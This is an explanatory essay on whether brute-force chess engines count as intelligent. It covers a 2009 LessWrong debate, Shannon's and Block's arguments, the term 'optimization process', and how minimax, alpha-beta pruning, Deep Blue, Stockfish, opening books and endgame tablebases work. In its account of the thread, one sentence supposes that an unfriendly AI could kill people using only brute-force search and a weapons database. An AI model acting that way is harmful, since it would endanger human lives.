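# Whether Brute-Force Search Counts as Intelligence: Chess Engines and the Term "Optimization Process"

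## The dispute and the terms it uses

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. The classic kind searches through positions that could arise from the one on the board, scores them, and works backwards to the move with the best prospects. Engines have been stronger than the best human players since around the turn of the century, but people disagree about whether to call them intelligent. Some say that anything which plays chess this well is intelligent, at least at chess. Others say that searching millions of positions is fast calculation, not intelligence. Some writers, mostly people worried about the risks of advanced AI, would rather drop the word and speak of "optimization processes", or of what a system can do.

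Commenters debated these positions in July 2009 in a thread on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had started that year. One commenter wrote that, from what they had last read, the better chess programs still relied mainly on brute-force search, with minor tricks for pruning it and enormous databases of openings and endgames. The commenter asked whether any chess programs deserved to be called intelligent.

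Someone replied "So what?" and argued that an unfriendly AI (the forum's term for a powerful AI whose goals are bad for humans) could still kill people if it used only brute-force search and a large database of weapons technology. The first commenter agreed but called this irrelevant. The question was whether such a program was intelligent, and nobody had doubted that it could be powerful. Its power would settle the question only if somebody argued that being powerful and being intelligent were the same thing. When asked for a criterion of intelligence, one doubter admitted to having none but claimed to recognize intelligence on sight. One commenter saw this sort of difficulty as a reason to change the vocabulary, writing that the more they talked to people about intelligence, the wiser it seemed of Yudkowsky and his colleagues to have abandoned the term for "optimization process".

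### Three questions in one thread

The commenters were partly talking past each other, because the thread runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The question *How powerful is the program?* is about results. In chess it is easy to answer by having the program play people and other programs and counting its wins, which requires no definition of intelligence. The "So what?" reply is about power and the harm it could do.

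Counting a chess engine's wins is not enough to settle whether it deserves to be called intelligent. Two people can agree on every game the engine has played and every line of its code, and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because they apply the word by different criteria.

*Does chess require intelligence at all?* This question is about the game, not any particular program. Someone in the thread argued that if brute-force search with a few simple optimizations works extremely well on a problem, the problem does not require intelligence, and gave number-factoring programs as a parallel. Another comment made the milder point that chess happens to suit brute force, whereas researchers trying to make robots walk had turned to other techniques, such as machine learning.

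The question about the word and the question about the game constrain each other. Consider these claims:

- Playing chess well requires intelligence.
- Engines play chess well.
- Engines are not intelligent.

These claims cannot all be true. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who wrote the founding papers on computer chess, anticipated the problem when the second claim was still a prediction. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) wrote that because people generally think skilful chess takes thinking, a machine that played it would "force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow the concept of thinking further. Once engines did play well, people had to give up either the first claim or the third. The commenter with the factoring programs gave up the first, while the "So what?" reply leaves the choice open.

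"Requires" is ambiguous, though. Perhaps a person cannot play strong chess without intelligence, because human brains have no other way to do it, but a machine can. In that case, a well-played game would be good evidence of intelligence in a person but no evidence of it in an engine, even if the moves were identical.

### Why chess

Chess was a good test case because its rules and goal are exact and the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Shannon (1950) added in *A Chess-Playing Machine* that a machine can play a human opponent, which gives a clear measure of its ability. Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, had already based the first version of his imitation game on chess in 1948. In the imitation game, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining some 200 million positions a second. The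 Californian broadcaster KQED later described the feat as brute force, and as a triumph of engineering more than of artificial intelligence.

### The parts of an engine

*Search* means generating possible continuations of the game, starting with a move, then the replies to it, then the replies to those. The number of continuations grows too quickly for a machine to generate them all. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives around a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A machine that calculated one such game every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

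An engine therefore has to stop searching before the end of the game and use an *evaluation function*, which scores a position without further search. The simplest version adds up the value of each side's pieces, counting a queen as nine pawns, a rook as five, and a bishop or knight as about three. Better versions add terms for other features, such as how freely the pieces can move and how exposed the king is. Shannon drew these terms from the maxims of strong players and warned that they were valid only statistically, because probably every principle of chess is contradicted by some position.

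*Pruning* means skipping branches of the search. The standard method, alpha-beta pruning, skips branches that provably cannot change the result. An engine can also skip branches because their moves look unpromising, but it then risks missing something.

The commenter's list ends with two kinds of stored knowledge. An *opening book* is a list of moves for the start of the game. An *endgame tablebase* is a database of the exact result of every position with few pieces left. When either applies, the engine can look up its move instead of calculating it.

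The last term, *brute force*, carries most of the disdain. Strictly, it means trying all possibilities in turn, and Shannon's figures show why no engine can do that for a whole game of chess. In practice, people use it loosely for engines that examine very many positions but skip most of the rest. Early programs were more selective: according to *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (Netanyahu, 2010), most programs until the mid-1970s tried to imitate human thinking, using a good deal of chess knowledge to pick a few "plausible" moves at each point and ignoring the others. Faster machines and better algorithms then made the less selective approach stronger. Most programs today are closer to brute force but keep some of the old selectivity, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* entry.

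The Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud while they chose a move. In one case, which Shannon described as typical, the master considered 44 positions in all. Deep Blue examined several million times as many every second. Long before any machine could play a decent game, Shannon wrote that his own proposed strategies gave the impression of relying too much on "brute force" and too little on logical analysis. He compared the result to a beginner who has learned a few principles and calculates with tremendous energy and accuracy but has no experience of the game. Masters recognize hundreds or thousands of familiar situations, and this recognition guides their calculation. Shannon still thought that designers should make computers calculate more than people do rather than copy the master, because computers are fast and accurate but bad at recognition.

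### The process view and the performance view

When people disagree about whether Deep Blue's chess was intelligent, they often disagree first about what sort of fact would settle it.

On the *performance view*, whether something is intelligent depends only on what it achieves. Shannon said that if thinking is a property of external actions and not of internal method, then the chess machine is surely thinking. Someone who holds this view need not count one lucky win as intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block argued against the view in his 1981 essay *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, but he first repaired it. In his repaired version, which concerns conversation, intelligence is the *capacity* to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say, including things nobody actually says. For chess, the equivalent would be the capacity to find good moves in any position, against any opponent. A system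 with this capacity still has it when it is switched off or losing on purpose.

On the *process view*, whether something is intelligent depends on how it reaches its results. Block calls this "psychologism". In his strong version, there could be two systems that would behave identically whatever anyone said to them, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they work differently inside.

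Block's main example is a conversation machine. The number of conversations that people can type within an hour is enormous but finite. Suppose that a very large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one party's side makes sense. The machine only looks up replies in this list. When someone types a sentence, it finds a listed conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line, and it continues this way for the hour. By the standard of the performance view, the machine is intelligent because it responds sensibly to everything. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence on show belongs to the programmers.

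Chess has a counterpart to this machine. Shannon considered a "dictionary" listing the correct move for every possible position, but set it aside because it would need roughly 10^43 entries. If somebody could build it, it would play perfectly without calculating anything.

Block also gives a chess example that needs no impossible hardware. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, carries the second's reply back to the first, and so on. Each grandmaster faces brilliant play, but Jones, who got the trick from a comic book, contributes none of it. Block takes this to show that, under the concept of intelligence people already have, a performance that merely echoes someone else's intelligence is misleading evidence about the performer. Wolfgang von Kempelen's automaton, the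 most famous chess machine before computers, was a similar fraud. It toured for decades in the 18th and 19th centuries and played well because a strong human player was hiding inside it.

Block defends the process view against the charge that it is prejudiced in favour of brains like ours. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology works quite differently from ours, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His version of the process view rules out at least one method, replaying answers that somebody else thought of beforehand, but does not require any particular one. He also argues that if engineers one day give a machine general means of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it exhibits will be its own rather than theirs.

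Neither the process view nor the performance view alone settles whether a chess engine is intelligent. Those who hold the process view still have to say which processes qualify, and search is a hard case because an engine works out moves that no programmer thought of, but does so by a fixed routine. Those who hold the performance view have to say how wide a range of tasks intelligence requires, because Deep Blue could only play chess. "Intelligent" can also refer to a matter of degree, as when one person is more intelligent than another, or simply to having thought or reason. Block makes clear that he means the second, but a speaker who calls an engine "smarter than Kasparov at chess" may well mean the first.

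The word "intelligence" may also partly describe the person using it. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, which fits badly with his reputation for judging intelligence by performance alone.

### The replacement terms

The proposal to speak of optimization processes starts from a *preference ordering*, a ranking of possible outcomes from worst to best. A chess player ranks losing lowest, then drawing, then winning. An *optimization process* is a process that reliably brings about outcomes high in some preference ordering, however it works internally. Deep Blue fits this definition with respect to chess results. The word "reliably" matters because a program that picks legal moves at random could also beat a grandmaster, though Shannon put the chance at about one in 10^75.

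The preference ordering ranks the outcomes of the game, while the engine's evaluation function estimates how well the engine is doing during play. An engine can reach a position with an excellent score and still lose from it. In that case the evaluation was wrong, and the loss still ranks as low in the preference ordering as before.

The phrase "whatever its inner workings" puts the definition at odds with the process view. Shannon's impossible dictionary would be an optimization process, as are a program that searches and a human grandmaster. Yudkowsky wanted a term that would also cover natural selection, which produces well-adapted organisms without a mind. He also proposed a measure, *optimization power*, which expresses in bits how improbable an outcome at least as good would be without optimization.

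The other, more modest replacement is a *capability term*, which describes what a system can do but not whether it is intelligent. Examples are "beats any human at chess" and "finds a forced mate in three".

Both replacements describe a system by its results, as the performance view does, but they avoid the word "intelligent", which the performance view applies to systems for what they achieve. Someone who thinks Deep Blue had no intelligence at all can therefore agree that it was a powerful optimization process without changing how they use the word.

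## How an engine searches and what it leaves out

People who deny that chess engines are intelligent usually point to how they work, so the details of the search matter to the dispute.

Chess engines search because the functions they use to evaluate positions are only roughly right. If both sides play perfectly, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A function that always gave the right verdict would let a machine play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Shannon pointed out that such a function exists for Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. Anyone can tell who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column, and Westinghouse had already exhibited a machine that played Nim perfectly. Nobody knows a comparable rule for chess, and Shannon thought there would probably never be one, because the rules of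 chess are too arbitrary and complicated.

### Minimax

The possible continuations of a game form a *game tree*. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch leading to a new position. Programmers measure depth in *plies*, where one ply is one move by one player. The engine stops searching at positions called *leaves*, scores them with its evaluation function, and works out the scores of earlier positions from those.

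The engine chooses a move by *minimax*. If high scores favor the engine, it takes the move with the highest score on its own turns and assumes the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest. A move's score is therefore the score after the opponent's best reply. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores among the replies are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move, even if some replies to the other moves would give higher scores. In symbols, White looks for the move i with the largest value of min_j f(i, j), where f is the evaluation and j runs over Black's replies. To look two moves ahead for each side, the engine computes max min max min f, working back from the positions at the end of the search.

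This procedure can produce moves that look inspired. Shannon predicted that his machine would play "brilliantly" up to its limits. Without any instructions about sacrifices, it would readily give up a queen as long as the resulting checkmate or recovered material lay within reach of the search.

The computation required grows exponentially with search depth. If every position has b legal moves, a search to depth d has b^d leaves. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Branching Factor* entry puts the average at 35 to 38 moves per position. With b = 35, a search of six plies (three moves by each side) has about 1.84 billion leaves. Shannon's figure of 10^120 for a whole game comes from the same kind of calculation.

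### Alpha-beta pruning

An engine can find the same move as minimax while looking at far fewer leaves. Suppose it is choosing between moves A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A are worth 3 and 5 to the engine, and the opponent will choose the lower, so A is worth 3. The engine turns to B and finds that the first reply is worth 2. B is therefore worth 2 at most, which is less than A. B's other reply could be worth 100 or −100 without changing the decision, so the engine rejects B without examining that reply.

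Alpha-beta pruning is named after two numbers that the program tracks as it searches the tree: alpha, the score that the engine's side can already be sure of, and beta, the score that the opponent can already limit it to. Once a position's value is known to lie outside the range between them, its remaining moves cannot affect the choice at the root, so the program skips them, which programmers call a *cutoff*.

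People reason this way too. A player who sees that a move loses the queen doesn't check whether it also loses a rook. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, quoted in the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Alpha Beta* entry, said that alpha-beta "characterizes human play" but that Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers had not noticed it.

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out in 1975 how much the method can save in a tree with b moves everywhere and a fixed depth d. At best, alpha-beta examines

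b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

leaves, where the brackets round d/2 up and down respectively. With b = 35 and d = 6, this comes to 85,749 leaves instead of 1.84 billion. In the small example, b and d are both 2, and the formula gives 3. The engine did look at three leaves out of four.

The formula counts the positions needed for two proofs. To prove that the engine's side can get *at least* a certain score, the program needs only one good move on each of its own turns but has to check every reply by the opponent. This part of the tree branches only on the opponent's turns, so it has b^⌊d/2⌋ leaves. To prove that the engine's side can get *at most* that score, the program has to check all its own moves but needs only one good reply to each, which gives b^⌈d/2⌉ leaves. One leaf belongs to both proofs, so the formula subtracts 1 to avoid counting it twice. At its best, alpha-beta therefore roughly halves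 the exponent, which lets an engine search about twice as deep for the same work.

### Looking at the right move first

How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which the engine tries the moves, and in the worst case it saves nothing. Suppose B's other reply in the example is worth 7. If the engine starts with B, it has to look at both replies to establish that B is worth 2, and then at both replies to A. It also examines all four leaves if it starts with A but then looks at B's reply worth 7 before the one worth 2.

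The engine therefore needs a good guess about which moves are best before it searches them. It gets this guess through *iterative deepening*. It searches to depth one, then starts again to depth two, then three, and so on, each time beginning with the best move from the previous round. It also tries "killer moves" early, which are moves that have just produced cutoffs in neighbouring positions.

These guesses are very good. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) measured three tournament programs, one each for chess, checkers and Othello. In the more deeply searched parts of the tree, the first move tried produced more than 90 to 95 percent of the cutoffs. Near the leaves, the figure for the chess program was still roughly 90 percent. Other researchers had reported chess programs whose trees were between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum size.

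Plaat and colleagues thought that such comparisons overstated the programs' efficiency, for two reasons. Searches to an odd depth look more efficient than searches to an even depth, because most of the positions added in the last ply are ones where the program must check every move, so move ordering makes no difference. The usual "minimum" was also too large, because a program normally stops at the first move that produces a cutoff, even when another move would have produced one with less searching.

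Engines save further work by storing their results in a *transposition table*. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so an engine checks the table before searching a position. Plaat and colleagues found that this shrank the smallest possible tree for a nine-ply chess search by a factor of four. Using the table is a kind of lookup, but the engine computes the entries itself during the search, whereas an opening book or an endgame tablebase is prepared in advance.

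### Where to stop, and how to score

An evaluation function gives misleading results in the middle of an exchange. If White takes Black's queen and the search ends there, White seems to be a queen ahead, even though Black is about to take White's queen. Shannon concluded that engines should evaluate only quiet positions. Engines now run a *quiescence search*, which continues past the planned depth with captures and other forcing moves until the position is quiet.

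An engine that stops searching when a position looks quiet can still misjudge it. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, describes an endgame in which White trades queen for rook, wins Black's queen with a knight fork, and comes out a bishop and a knight ahead. Black is not in check and has nothing to capture, so an engine may treat the position as quiet and put White six or seven pawns ahead. But Black has a quiet king move that attacks both the bishop and the knight and wins one of them, which leaves the game a draw. If White gives a long series of checks before starting the exchange, Black's saving move falls beyond the engine's search depth, and the engine continues to score the position as a win for White.

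Shannon offered an example formula for scoring a position, which subtracts Black's total from White's. A side's total starts with the usual values of its pieces, loses half a pawn for every doubled, backward or isolated pawn, and gains a tenth of a pawn for every legal move. The king counts as 200 pawns, so losing it outweighs everything else combined. Shannon called the half and the tenth rough estimates, and noted that changing the coefficients would change the machine's style, so that large penalties for positional weaknesses, for example, would produce a positional player.

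Programmers kept this general form for decades. According to Regan, people put much ingenuity into choosing the features, but eventually set the weights through massive testing. A hand-written evaluation therefore gets some of its chess knowledge from human players and some from experiments.

### Pruning that gambles

Alpha-beta pruning never changes the engine's choice of move, but other kinds of pruning can. The idea of using these other kinds dates back to Shannon's paper, which divided chess programs into two types.

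A *type A* program examines every move to a fixed depth. Shannon calculated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move even if each evaluation took only a microsecond. The program would also play badly because it would stop searching after three moves even if a king was in check.

A *type B* program searches selectively. Shannon proposed one function to decide whether a position is stable enough to evaluate, and another to decide whether a move is worth exploring. The second would rate checks, captures and attacks highly, and would become stricter as the search went deeper. He warned against discarding moves that merely look bad, since a move that leaves a piece open to capture is often very strong. No filter of this kind is guaranteed to keep the best move.

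Today's engines take similar risks, usually by giving doubtful moves a shallower search. Two methods have made much of the difference:

- *Null-move pruning* starts from the fact that having the move is nearly always an advantage. The engine pretends to pass, which lets the opponent move twice in a row, and searches the result to a reduced depth. If its position is still good enough for a cutoff, the engine assumes that a real move would have been at least as good and looks no further. The assumption fails in *zugzwang*, where a player would be better off passing. Zugzwang arises mostly in endgames, where engines can take precautions.
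- *Late-move reductions* rely on the move ordering. The engine searches the first few moves at full depth and the rest at a lower depth. If it halves the depth for late moves, a forced mate that begins with one of them may stay hidden until the search is nominally twice as deep as the mate.

The *effective branching factor* measures how much smaller the search becomes. It is the number of branches per position in a uniform tree with the same size and depth as the actual search tree. Regan puts it at about 6 for alpha-beta with good move ordering, close to the square root of 35. Reductions bring it below 2. At a depth of 30 plies, a tree with a factor of 6 is about 200 trillion times as large as one with a factor of 2.

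Better chess software can outweigh a great deal of extra calculation. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times as fast. The newer engine probably also had a better evaluation function, so the result does not isolate the effect of pruning.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, 16 on each of its 30 nodes. Each chip could generate moves, evaluate positions and run an alpha-beta search. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, gives their speed as 2 to 2.5 million positions per second in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). That adds up to about a billion for the whole machine, but Deep Blue never came near this figure in play, because a search does not divide neatly among hundreds of processors. *Deep Blue* (2002), by Murray Campbell, Joseph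 Hoane and Hsu, reports that the machine averaged 126 million positions per second in the longer searches of its 1997 match and approached 200 million in quiet positions.

In three minutes, Deep Blue searched about 12 plies deep on average. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu wanted it to cover every line of play to some minimum depth to guard against simple blunders. Beyond that depth, it was highly selective and followed forcing lines much further. One method its builders had developed for this was the *singular extension*. When one move in a position is clearly better than all the others, the engine searches that move more deeply, because the assessment of the position depends so heavily on it. Thomas Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu subtitled their 1990 paper on the method "Adding selectivity to brute-force searching", so the machine's own builders did not mind the term "brute-force".

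Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. Its evaluation function recognized about 8,000 features, which covered material, piece placement, king safety and "tempo", the ability to keep making threats. The designers aimed to put every evaluation term from the chess books on the chip, and to add terms for every known weakness of computer players. The team adjusted the weights of positional features between games of the 1997 match. Hsu called the speed of the chips "secondary", though still important.

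Researchers disagreed at the time about whether speed alone would be enough. Around 1990, Hans Berliner, who built the rival machine Hitech, ran extensive self-play experiments with colleagues. They concluded that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce world-championship chess in the foreseeable future. Hsu's group predicted that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with extensions beyond 30, would reach an Elo rating of 3400. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent scores about 75 percent, and Kasparov's peak rating was 2851. Regan concludes that Deep Blue landed between the two forecasts. He estimates its rating at 2850, give or take 190, judging only by the quality of its moves in 1997.

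The magazine article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* makes a similar point more simply. Deep Blue lost its first match with Kasparov in 1996, even though it searched 100 million positions per second and the machine and its predecessors had become 4,000 times faster since 1985. IBM improved both the hardware and the software before the rematch. This is weak evidence about which change mattered, but speed alone is hard to credit for Kasparov's defeat in the rematch.

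### Stockfish

Stockfish is a free, open-source engine that volunteers develop. It won its 19th Top Chess Engine Championship in the season that ended in April 2026 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, 2026). The current release, Stockfish 19, dates from 5 September 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*, 2026), and the Stockfish project measured it at up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18. A neural network now evaluates positions, but the search still derives from alpha-beta.

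On the most powerful hardware, version 18 can search over 500 million positions per second, according to the Stockfish project, several times as many as Deep Blue. An ordinary computer manages far fewer. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's measurements, includes a test on a desktop processor at about 1.29 million per second. It also lists how many positions each version up to 18 needs to reach a given depth from the start of the game. For version 18, this works out as follows:

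| Depth in plies | Positions searched | Time at 1.29 million per second | Effective branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 782,174 | 0.6 seconds | 1.97 |
| 30 | 8.0 million | 6 seconds | 1.70 |
| 37 | 27.9 million | 22 seconds | 1.59 |

Engines therefore routinely search to depths in the twenties and thirties, and the Stockfish documentation describes a search to depth 24 as "shallow analysis". The branching factor keeps falling as the search gets deeper, and it has also fallen between versions. To reach depth 49, Stockfish 10 needs to search about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17.

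"Depth 30" is a nominal figure, because the engine searches only the most promising lines to that depth or more and uses reductions to cut most of the others short. A smaller tree doesn't always mean a better engine. Version 17.1 reached depth 30 with 6.1 million positions, fewer than the later version 18 needed.

Extra depth also adds less playing strength as the search gets deeper. When the project had Stockfish play against itself, searching nine plies instead of eight added 186 Elo points, but searching 18 instead of 17 added only 52.

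### How well "brute force" describes them

Neither machine used "brute force" in the strict sense of trying all possibilities. At 126 million positions per second, Deep Blue searched about 23 billion in three minutes. The comparison below shows how far off the term is by estimating how deep each machine could have searched by other methods with the same number of positions. It assumes 35 legal moves in every position.

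| | Deep Blue, three minutes | Stockfish 18, search to depth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions searched | 23 billion | 8 million |
| Depth if it examined everything | 6 plies | 4 plies |
| Depth with perfect alpha-beta alone | 12 plies | 8 plies |
| Depth reached | about 12 plies | 30 plies (nominal) |

These figures are rough because real trees are uneven, transpositions save work, and Deep Blue used part of its search on extensions. The Stockfish figure comes from the opening position, which has only 20 legal moves. But even with 20 moves in every position, perfect alpha-beta would reach only depth 10 after searching 8 million positions.

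Deep Blue searched to roughly the depth expected of a machine that skips only lines that cannot affect its choice of move. "Brute force" in the loose sense fairly describes that part of its search, but the term leaves out the search extensions and the 8,000 features used to evaluate positions.

The term "brute force" fits Stockfish much less well. Stockfish does examine an enormous number of positions, and a human master, who considers a few dozen, works very differently. But it reaches depth 30 only by giving most legal moves at most a brief search at nearly every point in the tree, at the risk of missing a good one. The Chessprogramming wiki classes most modern programs as closer to type A, which is right in that they start with all the legal moves rather than a short list of plausible ones. But Stockfish is closer to type B in how it divides its effort among those moves.

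## Stored openings and endgames

An engine can look up a move instead of searching for it, either in an opening book, which records what players have done in the past, or in an endgame tablebase, which amounts to a proof of what happens under perfect play.

### Opening books

To make an opening book, a programmer runs a large collection of games through a short program. The program computes an identifying number for each opening position and uses it to index the moves that players chose there and the results of their games. During play, the engine computes the number for the current position and looks it up in the book. If it finds an entry, it plays one of the stored moves at once, often choosing partly at random so that its games vary. Otherwise it starts searching.

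In *How many Elo points is a book?*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, a programmer describes building an opening book in about an hour from some three million games, choosing moves by how often players had made them. Another programmer also counted wins, draws and losses, and added a correction to keep the engine from relying on moves that had scored well in only a few games. Neither method can identify a popular move as a mistake if no opponent has exploited it yet.

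Estimates of how much an opening book strengthens an engine vary widely. The first programmer's engine scored 63 percent against a copy of itself without the book, an advantage of roughly 100 Elo points. A commenter in the thread thought a good book could add more than 200 points to an engine rated 2200 in fast games, but less with longer thinking times or in engines that handle openings well themselves. Robert Allgeuer found much smaller effects with the engine Crafty. In *Crafty Book Test revisited*, Allgeuer (2004) recalls an earlier test that suggested a gain below 30 points, too small to be statistically significant. After further tests, Allgeuer estimated that books add probably no more than about 40 points.

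Commenters in *How much benefit from opening book?* discuss someone else's tournament, which ran the same version of Stockfish with 18 different opening books and once without a book. The engine without a book came sixth, 17 points behind the winner. But only 50 games were played, and one commenter estimated that it would take 1,000 to 2,000 for a gap of that size to mean much. Another suggested that a book can even hurt an engine, because the book's moves serve the plans of the players it came from, and the engine's search may not find those plans when the book runs out. These tests were run by hobbyists on different engines, so they support only the loose conclusion that books help weak engines more than strong ones.

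### Building a tablebase backwards

The makers of a tablebase start from positions where the game is already over and work backwards, which programmers call *retrograde analysis*. For a given set of pieces, the program proceeds as follows:

1. List every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
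4. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they add no new marks. The remaining positions are draws.

In the endgame of king and queen against king, symmetry lets the program consider only ten squares for the lone king. That leaves at most 60 squares for the other king and 62 for the queen, or 37,200 arrangements. With White's king on c6, the queen on h7 and White to move, the queen mates on b7 if Black's king is on b8, and on d7 if it is on d8. The program marks both positions as won for White. If Black's king is on c8 with Black to move, its only legal moves are to b8 and d8, so the program marks this position as lost for Black. Any position from which White can reach this one by moving the king to c6 is therefore also a win for White.

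A capture or a pawn promotion produces a position with different pieces, so the program needs the tables for those pieces first. People therefore build tablebases from the smallest endings upwards.

Retrograde analysis uses no evaluation function and no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. It is also "brute force" in the strict sense that the engine's search is not, because the program really does go through every possibility. The cost is the number of positions, which grows by a factor of about 100 with each piece at the current frontier:

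| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Size of the Syzygy tables |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 1,500 to 2,000 TB (estimate) |

Stockfish uses the Syzygy format for its endgame tables, which the programmer Ronald de Man designed. Bojun Guo finished the seven-piece set in 2018 after five months of computing, partly on a machine with more than a terabyte of memory, as revoof reported in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Compression reduces the tables to about 0.35 bits per position, less than the one bit needed to store a separate "yes" or "no" for each.

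Endgame tables for eight pieces are still incomplete. In February 2026 the free chess site Lichess published 63 tebibytes of tables covering about 1.3 percent of eight-piece positions. According to Lichess' *Op1*, Marc Bourzutschky chose a subset that he could compute without the rest. Each position has a white pawn and a black pawn facing each other on the same file, so neither can promote until there is a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece ending that is already in the tables. Such pawns are common, and about half of the eight-piece endings in practical games belong to the subset.

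In May 2026, De Man, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, announced a program that can in principle produce all 2,520 eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware. By the end of that month he had made two, one for six knights against a lone king and one for four knights against two rooks. He did not expect anyone to finish the set before the end of 2030, and thought the main problem was finding someone to host two petabytes of data.

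Play from these tables can look senseless to experts. In one seven-piece ending, the winning side needs 517 moves to force a favourable capture. Bill Dubuque, a contributor to a mathematics mailing list, described an older example in a 1996 message, *brute-force vs. intuition in math & chess*. With queen and pawn against queen, in the table's best line, White's king travels around the board more than once before the pawn can safely promote. Specialists who studied the line doubted that people would ever understand the reasons for it in detail.

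### How much strength the tables add

Stockfish uses the tables long before the board is down to seven pieces. When its search reaches a position that the tables cover, it can use the exact result instead of an estimate. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, if the position on the board is in the tables, the engine first discards every move that would give up the win or the draw, then usually searches the remaining moves.

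Endgame tables add surprisingly little to Stockfish's strength. The Stockfish project played versions of the engine with six-piece tables against the same versions without them, at ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. For versions 6 to 11, the tables were worth about 15 Elo points, which turns an even match into a score of about 52 percent. The gain fell to 7 points in version 12, the first with a neural network for evaluation, and to 2.7 in version 15. *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025) reported a gain of 1.26 points for version 17.1 after 50,000 games, with a margin of error of 1.46, so the testers could not be sure that the tables helped at all.

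Seven-piece tables also seem to add little to Stockfish's strength. *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish* (Uski, 2025) reported a gain of 1.77 points, give or take 1.53, over 38,184 games. The testers had loaded 8.5 terabytes into memory, many times the size of the six-piece set, though another poster objected that the test had used six-piece tables. For comparison, searching 18 plies instead of 17 gained Stockfish 52 points.

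These figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the games started from positions in which White already stood better, and one TalkChess member wondered whether many of them were decided before the endgame. Second, an engine running without the tables may still benefit from them. In another TalkChess thread, *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), Guy Russo points out that the data used to train engines' neural networks included tablebase results, so the evaluation function may retain some of the tables' information.

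### Checkers

Stored endings matter much more for proving a result than for winning games. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They had run computers on the problem almost continuously since 1989.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many to evaluate one by one, so the team worked from both ends of the game. They worked backwards from the end to compute the exact result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all. They also searched forwards from the start for lines of play that reached these positions, and any line that did had an exact value.

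The databases cover only about one checkers position in 13 million, but the proof did not need most of the others. Proving a draw means showing that each side can avoid losing, and as in alpha-beta pruning, one adequate move on each of that side's turns is enough. The team also used its playing program, Chinook, to estimate which positions were promising to prove. A bad estimate could waste time but could not make the proof wrong, because the proof relied only on exact results.

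This is a *weak* solution. It establishes the value of the starting position and how to secure it, but it doesn't give the best move in every position that players could reach by making mistakes. A tablebase is a *strong* solution of the endings it covers, because it includes every position in them. Nobody has solved chess in either sense.

### Whether looking up an answer is thinking

A player with a tablebase can play any seven-piece ending without error by looking up each move. Many people would say that this is not thinking. Block argued from the same intuition that behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is intelligent. His example was his conversation machine, which looks up its replies in a list of sensible conversations.

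Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, which produces sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions. Block's programmers finish their work before the conversation starts, so the machine has the capacity to reply sensibly on its own, which is all that the performance view requires. But if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance as a reply to exactly that conversation. Block says that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, and admits that he cannot say much more about what it is.

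A common reply is that the table could not exist. Even if only ten words could sensibly follow each word the questioner types, a thousand words in the hour would require the programmers to prepare for 10^1000 possibilities, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

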